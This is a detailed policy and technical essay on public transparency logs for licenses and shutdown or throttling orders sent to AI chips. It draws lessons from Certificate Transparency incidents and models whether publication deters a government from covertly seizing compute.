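If the authority has to log every license as well as every command, readers can notice a missing license, but only if they know which licenses to expect. The authority would therefore also have to log a register of active chips and add an entry whenever a chip enters or leaves service. An outsider who saw weekly renewals fall from 1,000,000 to 960,000 could then check whether an owner had signed an entry retiring 40,000 chips.

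Some gaps will be innocent, because owners switch chips off or forget to apply. The log should therefore include each owner's signed request and, within a fixed time, either a license or a refusal with reasons. An unanswered request would be public evidence of non-renewal. The log operator has to accept requests directly from owners, since an authority that could filter them would drop the ones it meant to ignore.

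The public would get some warning if the authority had to publish each license three days before the previous one expired. About 5,700 of Owner 7's licenses come up for renewal each day, so if the authority stopped renewing them, readers of the log could count about 17,000 missing licenses by the time the first chip stopped. Both of Petrie's designs would allow early renewal, because a firmware-licensed chip can store several licenses and a security block can add to an allowance that has not run out. A legitimate shutdown by non-renewal would also take three days longer, but the authority could still send a logged disable order to any chips it can reach.

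Logging the complete license would also let the chip's owner fetch it without relying on the manufacturer. Petrie suggests that the regulator sign the licenses and the manufacturer distribute them from its existing servers, which would let the manufacturer hold up a license that the regulator had approved. Each license works only in the chip it names, so nobody else gains anything by copying it from the public log. Logged renewals would also help with what Aarne and Petrie call the missing chips problem, in which a government claims to have lost chips that it may have moved to a secret data center. Other governments could confirm that nobody had renewed those chips' licenses.

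The embedded design would produce far too many licenses to log one by one. For a fleet of a million chips, each with 1,000 security blocks whose licenses are renewed twice a day, the authority would sign two billion licenses daily. At 1,000 bytes per entry, the log would grow by 2 terabytes a day. The authority could instead log one entry per owner per renewal, containing the root of a hash tree of that owner's licenses, and publish the licenses separately.

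### One license for every chip

In *d/acc* (2025), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin suggests putting a trusted chip in industrial AI hardware. The chip would let the hardware run only if it received three signatures a week, one from each of three major international bodies, including at least one with no military ties. The signatures would not name a device, so the signers would have to authorize every machine or none and could not single anyone out. The hardware could also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain. Such a proof shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Buterin wants to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two if AI becomes dangerous.

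Such a log would need only 52 entries a year, and a missing entry would be obvious because every chip would stop. The authority could not quietly cut off one owner, since any other owner could pass on the same few hundred bytes. But the authority also could not stop a single smuggler or reckless project without stopping the rest of the fleet, so the scheme gives up most of what export-control advocates want from remote control.

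Requiring all three signatures also gives each body a veto over the world's AI chips. Aarne and Petrie discuss the opposite arrangement, in which a chip needs a license from only one of several major states and would stop only if all of them refused. This arrangement protects owners well, but a state could publicly agree to a shutdown and secretly keep licensing its own chips. If chips accepted only published licenses, the other states would be able to see that it was still issuing them.

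A license shared by all chips can't be tied to one chip's random number, so it would have to carry something like a week number. A chip without a trustworthy clock can check that number only against the last one it used. Someone who kept chips in storage for 50 weeks could give them the 50 licenses they had missed, one after another, and run them for almost a year into a global pause.

### Licenses that last until a published revocation

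A license could instead remain valid until the authority publishes an order revoking it. The authority would then have to issue a revocation to disable owner 7's chips, and a log of commands would be enough to reveal it. But a chip that hasn't received a revocation can't detect whether one exists. A smuggler could keep the chips running indefinitely by unplugging the network cable, which defeats the main reason for licensing them. A legitimate owner might do the same after reading in the public log that a revocation was coming.

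Combining this idea with Buterin's would fix much of the problem. Each week the authority would publish one license, valid for every chip except those on an attached list. A smuggler who disconnected would not receive the weekly license. To stop owner 7, the authority would have to add 40,000 chip IDs to the public list. At 16 bytes each, those IDs would take up 640 kilobytes. Stored chips without a clock could still use licenses issued before the chips were revoked.

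The table compares these options, assuming that chips also reject unlogged commands.

| Design | Can the authority stop one owner? | Can it do so without a public trace? | Does it stop a smuggled, disconnected chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring licenses, with only commands logged | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expiring licenses, with every request and renewal logged | Yes | No | Yes |
| One license for all chips | No | Not applicable | Only by stopping every chip |
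| License valid until a published revocation | Yes | No | No |
| Weekly license for all chips, with a list of exceptions | Yes | No | Yes, once stored licenses run out |

Logging every request and renewal is probably the easiest option to adopt, because it works with both of Petrie's designs without changing them. The weekly license with exceptions protects better against covert seizure, since the authority has to act in public to cut anyone off, but it would need a new license format and preferably a clock in every chip.

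A chip could also fall back to a restricted mode when its license lapses, instead of stopping. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips might always allow any computation in sufficiently small clusters. This would leave the victim with some working computers, but it would not expose non-renewal. They expect it to be very difficult to build into early versions.

### What an entry contains

A chip needs fields that it can check automatically, while owners, courts and journalists need to know who ordered what and why. An order to throttle owner 7's chips might look like this:

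| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Number and time | Entry 1,001, March 3, 14:05 UTC |
| Action | Throttle to 50% of normal speed |
| Scope | Owner 7, 40,000 chips, root hash of the list of chip IDs |
| Legal basis | Section of the statute and number of the court order |
| Signer | Office, responsible official and signing key |
| Expiry | March 17, 14:05 UTC |

The scope field stops the authority from logging an order for 400 chips and then using it on 40,000, which an inclusion proof alone can't do. The authority puts the IDs of the affected chips in a separate hash tree and records the number of chips and the tree's root in the log entry. A chip obeys only if it also receives a proof that its ID is in this tree. A tree for 400 chips has exactly 400 places, so a 401st chip can't get a valid proof. For 40,000 chips, each proof takes at most 16 hashes, or 512 bytes.

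The expiry date prevents a temporary measure from becoming permanent through neglect. If no order could last more than 14 days, keeping owner 7 throttled for a year would take at least 26 entries, and an official would have to put their name to each one. A throttled chip that is still counting cycles can easily measure the 14 days, but one that has shut down needs a separate clock.

The legal-basis field commits an official to a stated reason that a court can test later, though no chip can judge that reason itself. Naming the office as well as the key helps expose stolen keys, because officials can check the log for orders they never gave. Some of these details may have to stay secret for a while, and sealed entries could hide them without hiding the order itself.

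The chip could also keep its own record. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion to Aarne and Petrie's report, calls for enough permanent memory on the guarantee processor to hold months of logs. These logs would mainly record what the owner computes, and might stay on site like an airplane's black box or go to regulators after a delay. The same memory could hold every command the chip had obeyed. If owner 7's chips had recorded 12 commands and the public log showed 11, the owner would have good evidence that somebody had bypassed the log.

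### Changes to keys, firmware and rules

In Petrie's firmware design, the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, and the chip trusts any firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Whoever holds the manufacturer's signing key can therefore replace the regulator's key or remove the check for publication without sending a governance command. For this reason, the log has to include every firmware release, with a hash of the software, and every change to the oldest version that chips will accept. It also has to include new and retired signing keys and changes to the list of logs and witnesses that chips trust.

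The embedded design wires the public key into the circuit so that nobody can quietly change it. But if the witnesses' keys were also wired in, a chip would depend for its whole life on organizations chosen before it left the factory. Some of them might close or come under the authority's control within a few years. A reasonable compromise would be to wire in a rule that a new list of witnesses takes effect only if most of the old witnesses have signed it and it has appeared in the old log.

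A rule change can also work as a shutdown order. Aarne and Petrie note that a majority of governments could adopt a rule that throttles a type of chip used mainly by one country. Their guarantee processor also needs new software about every three months, and to prevent deadlock, a majority of governments, or even one, could extend the life of the old version. They warn that a government might publicly accept stricter rules while secretly signing extensions for its own data centers, whose chips could not detect that newer rules existed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips report their software version and that the signing devices number whatever they sign. Another remedy would be to make chips reject any extension without proof that it was published.

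Withholding other permissions can disable a chip as effectively as withholding a license. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes an optional system in which chips must ask an outside authority before they exchange data with one another, and the authority may limit the bandwidth or duration. A refusal would stop a large training run even if every chip were licensed and working. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first report in the series, mentions licenses for particular kinds of computation and limits on where a chip may operate. It would be safest to log every permission a chip needs to work at full speed.

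Servers can already check their software against a log. Mullvad's *System Transparency* describes machines that verify each piece of software at startup with both the owner's key and a transparency log's key, so that only logged software runs. The open-source library *boot transparency* can do this kind of check with or without a network connection. AI chips could check new firmware the same way.

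### How a chip checks that a command is public

A chip can't read the whole log, and a chip in a secure data center may have no connection to it. The authority would therefore have to attach a proof of publication to the command.

Kaptchuk, Green and Miers (2019), in *Giving State to the Stateless*, studied this arrangement for enclaves, small protected processors inside computers that may be under an attacker's control. The computer posts a message to a public ledger and receives a proof, and the enclave continues only after checking the proof. One of their applications is compulsory logging of access to sensitive files. A user who wants to open a file must first publish its name, encrypted so that only an auditor can read it, and the enclave then decrypts only that file. A chip likewise couldn't force anyone to log a command, but it could refuse to do anything further until they had.

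For the order to throttle owner 7's chips, the procedure would run as follows:

1. The authority fills in the fields of the entry and signs it.
2. The log operator checks the signature, adds the order to the log as entry 1,001 and signs a new tree head.
3. The operator sends the tree head to the five witnesses, and at least four countersign it.
4. The operator returns the entry's position, its inclusion proof, the tree head and the witnesses' signatures to the authority.
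5. The authority sends all this to the 40,000 chips along with the order, adding for each chip the proof that its ID is within the scope.
6. The chip checks every signature and both proofs. It also checks that the order has not expired and that the entry number is higher than that of any order it has already obeyed. If anything fails, it ignores the order.

The last two checks in step 6 are necessary because a proof of publication never expires. Kaptchuk and colleagues warn that an enclave without a trusted clock will accept an old copy of the ledger just as it would a new one.

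Along with the order, the chip receives at most about 1.2 kilobytes: up to 320 bytes for an inclusion proof for 1,001 entries, up to 512 for the scope proof, and 384 for six signatures. The Go package *proof* (2026) provides a suitable format, which bundles an entry's position, its hashes and the signed tree head, and *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*, by Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, sets out another in a proposed internet standard.

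A blockchain would be slower and, for this purpose, possibly weaker. Kaptchuk and colleagues built their prototype with Bitcoin, and its enclave waited for six blocks, about an hour, before acting. Checking the proof took the enclave about half a millisecond. They estimated that forging a chain of seven blocks would cost an attacker at least 87.5 bitcoins in lost mining rewards, but noted that one forgery might work against many enclaves. If it worked against 40,000 chips, the cost would be about 0.002 bitcoins per chip.

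A large group of witnesses would be much harder to corrupt than five. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to merge thousands of signatures into one of about 100 bytes that a device can check offline. In tests, 8,000 witnesses signed a statement in about two seconds. An attacker who had stolen the authority's key and controlled the victim's internet connection would still have to show the forged statement to honest witnesses or compromise a great many witnesses. Unlike witnesses that see only tree heads, these also see the statement itself and can publish copies, which would make it harder for a log operator to get an order countersigned and then withhold its text.

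Proof of publication shows only that the command entered the log before it reached the chip, perhaps two seconds before. To give people time to react, the chip could wait an hour after checking the proof before carrying out the command. But the delay would also let an owner who was doing something dangerous continue for another hour.

The proof protects the owner from the authority, but it does not protect the authority from a dishonest owner, who controls the chip's connection and can discard any command before it arrives.

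### When the log is down

Suppose two of the five witnesses are offline when the authority urgently wants to stop owner 7. Proof of publication requires four witness signatures, so the authority can't obtain it. The chip's designers must decide in advance whether the chip should obey the command without that proof.

If a chip obeys unlogged commands when the log is down, the log offers little protection. The chip can detect only that a command lacks proof of logging, not why, so an exception for outages would cover every unlogged command. An authority planning a covert seizure could switch off the log, or leave out the proof and blame a fault.

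If the chip refuses, owner 7 keeps working until the witnesses return or its licenses run out, which could take a week. Anyone who expected a shutdown order would also have a reason to attack the witnesses. Refusal is still probably the better rule for orders to disable or throttle, because the authority can send police to a known data center, whereas the victims of a covert seizure may have no other protection.

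A second log with a different operator and different witnesses would make the dilemma rarer. If each log is available 99% of the time, each is down for about 88 hours a year, but two logs that fail independently are down at the same time for less than one hour a year. Monitors would have to read both, because the authority could publish in either.

The same strictness would be dangerous for licenses, because an outage would also halt renewals. If chips renewed their licenses three days before expiry, the first chips would stop on the third day of the outage. About 143,000 more would then stop each day, and the whole fleet would be down by the tenth day.

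Chips could avoid this by accepting a limited number of unlogged licenses, for example two in a row, which would keep them running for two more weeks. At worst, accepting one wrongly lets some chips run unseen for a while. But an authority might fake an outage, send unlogged licenses to its friends and leave out owner 7. An outage license that worked on every chip, as in Buterin's scheme, would prevent that favoritism, because the authority could not keep its friends' chips running without also keeping owner 7's running.

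Other failures call for simpler precautions. Petrie recommends licenses that last for days, so that if the network fails, owners have time to get new ones by satellite or on storage devices carried to the site. He also warns that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the licensing key would permanently disable the chips, and advises keeping encrypted backups in several places. If chips require a log's signature, the log's signing key needs the same backups.

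### Shutdowns that no log would record

A log can cover only the channels that the chip checks. The simplest way to bypass it is to cut the electricity. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip including cooling, owner 7's fleet needs about 60 megawatts, and a utility or someone with access to the right switch can cut that power without a signature. If the chips have embedded off-switches, they would then need new licenses to restart.

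Many AI companies rent their chips from a cloud provider. If the provider closes a company's account, the company loses its computing power, but the log would show nothing unusual because the chips keep working for other customers and their licenses are renewed on schedule. A government could achieve a good deal with a few requests to close accounts, especially where a handful of providers control most of the chips.

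Soldiers or police could also seize a building or remove the servers. This would be harder to hide from staff than a missing license, but the public log would record it only if the register of chips later showed a change of owner. Location checks offer a less visible way to disable chips. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that lock unless they can confirm they are near an approved landmark server. Whoever runs that server could disable all the chips around it by turning it off, and the outage might look like an ordinary fault.

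The most serious gap is a hidden key. If someone involved in designing or making a chip had secretly included a second public key, the chip would accept commands signed with the matching private key without checking that they had been published, and the official log would show no sign of this. Petrie recommends auditing the final design and taking apart a random sample of finished chips to compare them with it. If 4% of a fleet had the extra circuit, a sample of 100 would include at least one such chip about 98% of the time. Inspectors would still have to recognize the circuit among billions of transistors, and the comparison would not reveal a backdoor that was already in the approved design.

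For governments that distrust each other, Aarne and Petrie suggest passing everything through two security processors, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. A hidden key in one processor would then not be enough to issue false orders, but whoever planted it could still use it to cause a mismatch and lock a rival's chips.

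## Who runs the log and who checks it

Five groups take part in the log: the authority, the log operators, the witnesses, the monitors and the chip owners. Chip owners can compare what happened to their chips with what the log shows. The chip maker has no formal role, but it writes the firmware that checks that a command has been published.

### Which parties must be independent

Independence from the authority matters most for the witnesses, because they prevent split views. They also have to be independent of one another and answer to courts in different countries. The log operator should be separate from the authority too, or the authority could ignore license requests and withhold the text of orders. The chip maker and the authority could together replace the firmware, so neither should control the other.

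Monitors don't need to be neutral, because anyone can check their claims against the log. An owner, a rival government or a campaign group could act as a monitor. The system needs at least one competent monitor with no reason to withhold what it finds.

The table shows what different groups could hide if they were dishonest, assuming that chips require signatures from four of five witnesses and that the authority has to log every request and renewal.

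| Dishonest parties | What they could hide | What they could not hide |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The real reason for an order | The order itself, or how many chips it covers |
| Log operator | The text of new entries, while it refuses to release them | A change to an old entry |
| Authority and log operator | The text of an order, from everyone but its target | That the log has gained an entry |
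| Authority, log operator and three witnesses | The whole order, from everyone but its target | The order from the target, which could prove it by getting a copy to an outsider |
| Authority and all active monitors | A pattern that nobody else looks for | The entries, which anyone could read later |
| Authority and chip maker | Any shutdown, once the chips run altered firmware | The release of that firmware, if chips accept only logged firmware |

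Non-renewal leaves the victim with less evidence than an order does. If the authority and the log operator both ignored owner 7's license requests, the log would show readers that renewals were missing, but not that the owner had asked for them. The owner would need a second log or a witness willing to record the request.

Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, used automated proof software to work out when Certificate Transparency can identify every guilty party without blaming an innocent one. It fails if a log is dishonest, even when the monitor is honest, because an issuer and a log can give a browser a rogue certificate and hide it from the monitor. Chrome's partial remedy is SCT auditing. Browsers whose users have opted in send a random sample of the certificates they encounter to a monitor at Google, which checks that the logs contain them. Treitz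 proves that this removes the need to trust the log, but that comparing tree heads among participants does not.

Web users lose some privacy when they audit a log, because the certificates reveal which sites they visited. Chip owners would lose much less by forwarding each command they receive to several monitors, and a victim of covert seizure would usually want the seizure made public.

*CTng* (Kong, James and colleagues, 2026) would give monitors more power. Browsers would rely on updates that enough monitors had jointly signed, and a prototype with 32 monitors tolerates eight dishonest ones. A similar rule would prevent chips from accepting an order whose text the operator had withheld. But CTng's updates are hourly or daily, so an urgent shutdown would need a faster version.

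### How the logs exposed Symantec

In September 2015, Google discovered that Symantec, one of the web's largest certificate issuers, had issued an unauthorized certificate for google.com. Symantec reported issuing 23 test certificates without the permission of the five organizations concerned, which included Google and the browser maker Opera. Sleevi (2015), in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, wrote that Google then found several more in the logs with "a few minutes of work". Symantec added 164 certificates covering 76 domains to its count, plus 2,458 for unregistered domains. Google then required Symantec to log every new certificate from June 1, 2016.

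On January 19, 2017, the independent researcher Andrew Ayer posted about 270 suspicious certificates from the public logs, all containing the word "test" or "example". According to *Issue T*, part of Symantec's reply to the browser makers, 127 of them came from Symantec. CrossCert, a partner company that Symantec had authorized to approve certificates, was responsible for all 127.

The investigation that followed found problems that the logs could not have shown. Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) says that Symantec had let several organizations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known about security problems at those organizations for some time. The logs gave browser makers enough evidence to demand answers, and the browser makers had the power to insist on getting them.

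*Google plans to distrust all current Symantec certificates* (Böck, 2017) covered Google's first proposal in March 2017. After months of public argument, the browser makers and other specialists settled on a plan at the end of July. DigiCert, which bought Symantec's certificate business, would take over issuance by December 1. Chrome 66, due in April 2018, would reject certificates that Symantec had issued before June 2016, and Chrome 70, due that October, would reject the rest. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* confirms that Chrome carried out the plan in stages.

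Full distrust therefore came 21 months after Ayer's post. Much of that time went to letting websites replace their certificates, which was sensible for the web. An AI company with its chips disabled might not survive such a slow process.

### Certificates that nobody noticed

Cloudflare runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that tells devices where to find websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a small Croatian issuer, created 12 certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. An attacker who had one of these certificates and could intercept traffic might have impersonated the service to any device that trusted Fina. All 12 were in the public logs, but Cloudflare did not learn of them until September 2025, more than 18 months after the first.

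Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) is unusually frank about why. The company operates logs and sells a service that alerts customers to suspicious certificates, yet it missed the ones for its own address for three reasons:

- Its system did not send alerts about certificates for IP addresses.
- It had not built good enough filters, and there were too many certificates to review by hand.
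- The alerts were so noisy that it had not switched them on for all its domains.

Cloudflare nearly missed even the warnings from outside. Someone raised the matter on the forum Hacker News on September 1, and Cloudflare's staff mishandled two reports sent through its official channel over the next two days. On September 3 they picked up a message on a public mailing list and declared an incident about an hour later. That day, Zhang (2025) noted in the public *Incident Report* that three of the certificates were still valid. Fina had already revoked the other nine, the first of them after 33 minutes. Fina said it had entered the wrong addresses while running internal tests.

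Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. Microsoft trusted Fina by default, but Chrome, Firefox and Apple devices did not. Cloudflare also called the discovery lucky, because Fina could have left the certificates out of the log. Most programs that use a service like 1.1.1.1 don't require certificates to be logged.

The case of jabber.ru, a messaging service, is closer to covert seizure because the suspected culprit was a government. According to Red Sift, a company that sells monitoring, someone obtained a certificate for jabber.ru and used it to intercept traffic, allegedly German law enforcement. The certificate was in the logs the whole time, but nobody was checking them.

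Chip owners would be very unlikely to miss a shutdown, but they could overlook throttling. So each owner should run software that compares the commands its chips have obeyed with the log and raises an alarm if it finds a command that staff don't know about.

### How much the monitors miss

Most website owners rely on outside services to search the logs for them. Li, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild*, tested five of these services in October 2018 on the 1,000 most popular websites. Each service missed between 12.6% and 52.3% of the certificates in the combined results from all five. Searching the logs themselves was impractical for most owners because they would have had to download at least 28 gigabytes a day.

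*Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a later study by some of the same researchers, tested six services over 52 days in early 2020. Each service missed between 8.4% and 65.7% of 964,050 certificates at least once. Many of these certificates were only late, and crt.sh, the best performer, eventually returned every one. Other services had faults besides delay. Entrust's search returned at most 5,000 results for any website and was case-sensitive, so an attacker could have hidden a certificate from it by writing "fAceBOoK.cOm".

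Ayer, whose company sells the monitor Cert Spotter, disputes the earlier findings. In *Reliability of Monitors*, an online discussion that Kimura (2023) started, Ayer wrote that the researchers had read only the first page of Cert Spotter's multi-page answers and had counted certificates that browsers would reject anyway. When challenged, the researchers could not name one valid certificate that the service had missed. The 2020 data partly support this defense, since Cert Spotter also returned every certificate eventually.

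A command log would be much easier to monitor, since the example fleet's 52 gigabytes a year is less than website monitors had to download in two days in 2018. Fixed formats for names and actions would also prevent tricks with capital letters.

### When a log fails

In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, of which 16 ended the life of the log. In six cases a log never added certificates it had promised to add, and in five it added them too late. Another five were outages lasting several days, and four involved contradictory tree heads. Only one involved a stolen or exposed key. Ayer estimates that better software design would have prevented 12 to 18 of the failures.

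On June 30, 2021, Cert Spotter calculated the root of the first 65,569,149 entries in DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log and got a different answer from the one the log had signed. Ayer explains in agwa.name's *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) that one bit in the hash of one entry had flipped before DigiCert signed the tree head, probably because of faulty hardware or a cosmic ray. DigiCert could not correct the mistake without contradicting its own signature, so it had to close the log. Websites kept working because each certificate carries promises from more than one log.

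DigiCert reported another failure in May 2020, when attackers broke into one of its logs through a flaw in its management software and may have obtained the signing key. Chrome retired the log. O'Brien (2020), in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, explained that Chrome "cannot distinguish accidental misbehavior from intentional misbehavior". The rules for a log of shutdowns should also treat the two alike, because otherwise an authority caught altering an entry could claim that a cosmic ray had changed it.

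Chrome also looks for failures itself. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes a system that constantly checks whether logs are online, include the certificates they should, and have consistent trees. Engineers aim to respond to incidents within 24 hours. But in *DigiCert working to address log issues* (2025), a discussion about the failing Yeti 2025 log, a member of Chrome's team estimated that testing and introducing a replacement would take about 100 days. Chip makers would therefore need at least one spare log running before they shipped any chips.

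Public scrutiny of certificates depends heavily on a few people. Ayer found the suspicious Symantec certificates, caught the error in Yeti 2022 and compiled the list of failures. A command log would have far fewer users than the web and therefore fewer volunteers, so governments, owners or foundations would probably have to pay for several monitors.

### Who could enforce the rules against a government

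Browser makers can punish a certificate issuer by rejecting its certificates. If Chrome does this, most visitors to the websites that use those certificates see a warning, and the issuer loses its customers. The websites can switch to another issuer, so the browser maker can act without leaving much of the web unusable. Google also had its own motive in the Symantec case, since one of the certificates involved was for google.com.

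Most enforcement doesn't require anyone to make a decision. In December 2025, agwa.name's *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* reported that 16 issuers had made logging mistakes within a week, and that some or all major browsers had rejected the resulting certificates. A chip that ignores unlogged orders would enforce logging in the same way. It would also ignore a legitimate order if the proof that it was logged was badly assembled, so the authority should practice on test chips.

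Browsers can also reject an issuer that logs everything but behaves badly. The authority would be hard to reject in this way, because chips that stopped accepting its signatures would receive no more licenses and would eventually stop working, which would hurt their owners most.

Browser makers have stopped trusting a government body before. According to SSLMate, Ayer's company, they did so after CNNIC, the Chinese state agency that manages the country's internet domain, gave a company called MCS Holdings unrestricted power to issue certificates in 2015, and MCS used it to forge certificates for Google. But the main browser makers were American, and China had limited means of retaliating against them. NVIDIA would be in a weaker position against the United States, because the US government decides whether NVIDIA may export its best chips.

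Governments can also restrict the enforcers. Kong and colleagues warn that the European Union's eIDAS 2 regulation requires browsers to trust government-approved issuers and limits their freedom to remove unsafe ones. Fina was on the EU's list of trusted providers when it issued the certificates for 1.1.1.1. A government could pass a similar law requiring chip makers to keep accepting its orders.

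The chip makers could name a successor to the authority in advance. For example, if courts in three of five participating countries agreed that the authority had abused its power, a logged key change would transfer licensing to the successor. The authority could not prevent this without changing the firmware. However, three captured courts could use the same rule to take over the fleet, and a government strong enough to ignore its own courts might never agree to this arrangement. Several countries that supply essential chip parts might be able to insist on it together, but a chip maker acting alone almost certainly could not.

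### Looking for a pattern across owners

Owner 7 knows immediately when its own chips stop or receive an order, but it needs the log to tell whether other owners are getting the same treatment.

Suppose the authority issues 50 throttling orders in a year, and owner 7, which owns 4% of the chips, receives 30 of them. If the orders fell at random in proportion to chips, owner 7 would receive two on average, and the probability of it receiving 30 or more would be less than one in 10<sup>28</sup>, so the monitor can rule out chance.

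However, orders expire after 14 days, so 26 of owner 7's 30 orders may have belonged to a single measure that lasted all year. Owner 7 would then have faced five separate cases, and the other owners would have faced 20 in total if each of their orders was a separate case. That difference is far less striking, because if 25 cases fell at random on 20 owners of equal size, at least one owner would face five or more about one time in seven. A monitor should therefore count cases as well as orders.

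The monitor should also use the entries to add up the lost computing power. Halving the speed of 40,000 chips for 26 periods of 14 days loses about 175 million chip-hours. The monitor could then see whether the same official signed most of the orders, whether they relied on an unusual legal basis, and whether they began soon after owner 7 had criticized the government or refused it a contract.

The monitor still could not tell whether owner 7 deserved the orders. If owner 7 had committed 60% of the serious violations, an honest authority might have produced the same log. Orders show whom the authority punished but not whom it let off, and a private threat that worked would leave no entry. The authority could be required to log every investigation when it opens and closes, even if it kept the details secret for a while. A monitor could then compare how often investigations of different owners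 led to orders. If all the owners had similar records and only owner 7 was throttled, the authority would need to justify the difference.

A patient culprit might avoid such an obvious pattern by targeting several owners in turn. In the earlier example, where the authority disabled five owners' chips over several months, no owner would receive more than a fifth of the orders. The monitor would have to notice that the share of the fleet under orders kept growing, and ask who was gaining from it.

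### False entries and flooding

The authority writes its own entries, so it could publish misleading ones. The European Union has tried self-reporting on a large scale. Since September 2023, its Digital Services Act has required large online platforms to report each decision to remove or restrict content, and the reasons for it, to a public database.

Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The Digital Services Act's Transparency Database*, examined all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted to the database in its first 100 days. They compared the records with the platforms' own transparency reports and found many inconsistencies, most of them at X. The platforms only partly followed the database's intended structure, which did not fully suit what they had to report. Kaushal and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, studied 131 million records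 from November 2023 and concluded that the database's design left platforms a lot of discretion over what they disclosed.

The studies suggest that the authority's stated reasons would often be vague or wrong unless someone compared them with another source, although platforms are not governments and some of the errors were probably careless rather than deceptive. The scope proof already checks the number of chips. To help readers check the reasons, the log could let owners attach a signed reply to any order against them. Readers would at least know which orders the owners disputed, and a journalist could investigate 50 disputed orders a year individually.

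The authority could also hide an important entry among trivial ones. Suppose it adds 100 orders against friendly owners, each of which slows 50,000 chips by 1% for an hour. Owner 7's share of the year's orders falls from 60% to 20%. But the friendly owners lose only 50,000 chip-hours in total, less than 0.03% of what owner 7 lost. If a monitor ranked owners by lost chip-hours, the extra orders would barely affect the ranking.

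Outsiders could also flood the log if it accepted entries from anyone. Certificate logs prevent this by accepting only certificates from recognized issuers because, as Ayer points out, anyone can generate an unlimited number of certificates from unrecognized ones. A command log could accept entries only from the authority and registered owners, and allow one open license request per chip. An owner with 40,000 chips could then have at most 40,000 requests waiting.

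## Whether publication and later review deter a covert seizure

A public log could hinder a covert seizure in three ways. The culprit may fear punishment once the shutdowns become known. Other owners, courts and legislators may learn of the first shutdown early enough to stop the rest. And officials and companies that would be afraid to resist alone may resist together, because each knows the others can see the log too. Researchers have studied fear of punishment the most, but it is probably the weakest deterrent against someone who expects to win.

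### When an attempt pays

Suppose that a culprit weighs the likely gain from a seizure against the likely punishment. On average, the attempt pays if

*qG* − *d·s·L* > 0

where *q* is the chance of success, *G* the gain, *d* the chance that others detect the attempt, *s* the chance that punishment follows detection, and *L* the penalty. A log mainly raises *d*.

For most crimes, *s* barely depends on *q*, because a burglar who succeeds gains no power over the courts. Someone who seizes control of a country's computing power might gain that power, so we let *s* = 0.5(1 − *q*). Punishment is then impossible if the attempt is certain to succeed and has a 50% chance if it is certain to fail. Let *G* and *L* both be 100. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them.

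With a 20% chance of success, *s* is 0.4. If the culprit can act secretly and *d* is only 0.2, the attempt is worth 20 − 8 = +12. If a log raises *d* to 0.95, the attempt is worth 20 − 38 = −18, so a rational culprit would not try. With a 70% chance of success, *s* falls to 0.15 and the log makes much less difference.

| Chance of success | Value if secret (*d* = 0.2) | Value if logged (*d* = 0.95) |
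|---|---|---|
| 20% | +12 | −18 |
| 40% | +34 | +12 |
| 70% | +67 | +56 |

When *G* and *L* are equal, the attempt breaks even at *q* = 0.5*d* / (1 + 0.5*d*), which is 9% for the secret attempt and 32% for the logged one. Even if detection were certain, the break-even point would rise only to 33%, so a perfect log would not deter anyone who thought their chance of success was higher than that. Harsher penalties would not help much. Deterring a culprit with a 70% chance of success would require a penalty almost five times the gain, and someone who is risking life in prison to rule a country may already face the worst penalty available.

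Deterrence depends on the culprit's own estimate of *q*, and people who attempt covert seizures probably tend to overrate their chances. Publication helps against a confident culprit only if it makes the attempt less likely to succeed.

### Warning others in time

In the earlier example, the authority disabled the chips of five owners, one owner a month. Suppose that if it acts in secret, there is a 7% chance each month that somebody finds out and stops the plan. The chance of getting through all five months is then 0.93<sup>5</sup>, or about 70%. If the log triples the monthly chance of being stopped to 21%, the plan's chance of success falls to about 31%, just below the break-even point. Because opponents have five opportunities to stop the plan, they don't need to be especially alert.

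The culprit could respond by disabling all five owners' chips in one afternoon. That would shut down a fifth of the fleet at once, which everybody would notice even without a log. Suppose opponents would defeat this sudden attempt 40% of the time.

| Plan | Chance of success | Chance of detection | Value to the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner a month, in secret | 70% | 20% | +67 |
| One owner a month, with a log | 31% | 95% | −2 |
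| All five owners at once, with or without a log | 60% | 95% | +41 |

In this example, a public log makes the culprit switch from the slow, quiet plan to the sudden one, which is still worth attempting to the culprit. Something else must therefore deter the sudden plan, and the obvious candidate is enforced delay, such as the waiting period before a chip obeys an order or the three days' notice of a missing license. The delay would have to give opponents enough time to cut the plan's chance of success from 60% to less than 32%.

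Whether publication and later review deter a covert seizure depends on how fast people read the log and act on it. If they took as long as Cloudflare did to notice the false certificates for its own address, or as browsers did to finish rejecting Symantec's certificates, *q* would hardly change. The Starlink order became public long after the fighting around Kherson had moved on.

### Refusing together

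Nobody can carry out a seizure alone. An official has to sign the orders, engineers have to keep the servers running, and lawyers have to explain to the owners why they may not complain. These helpers gain much less than the leader but could face similar penalties. If a helper's gain is 10 and the penalty is still 100, taking part in a secret attempt with a 70% chance of success is worth +4, and a log lowers that to −7. The log could therefore deter the helpers while barely affecting the leader, especially if each entry names the official responsible.

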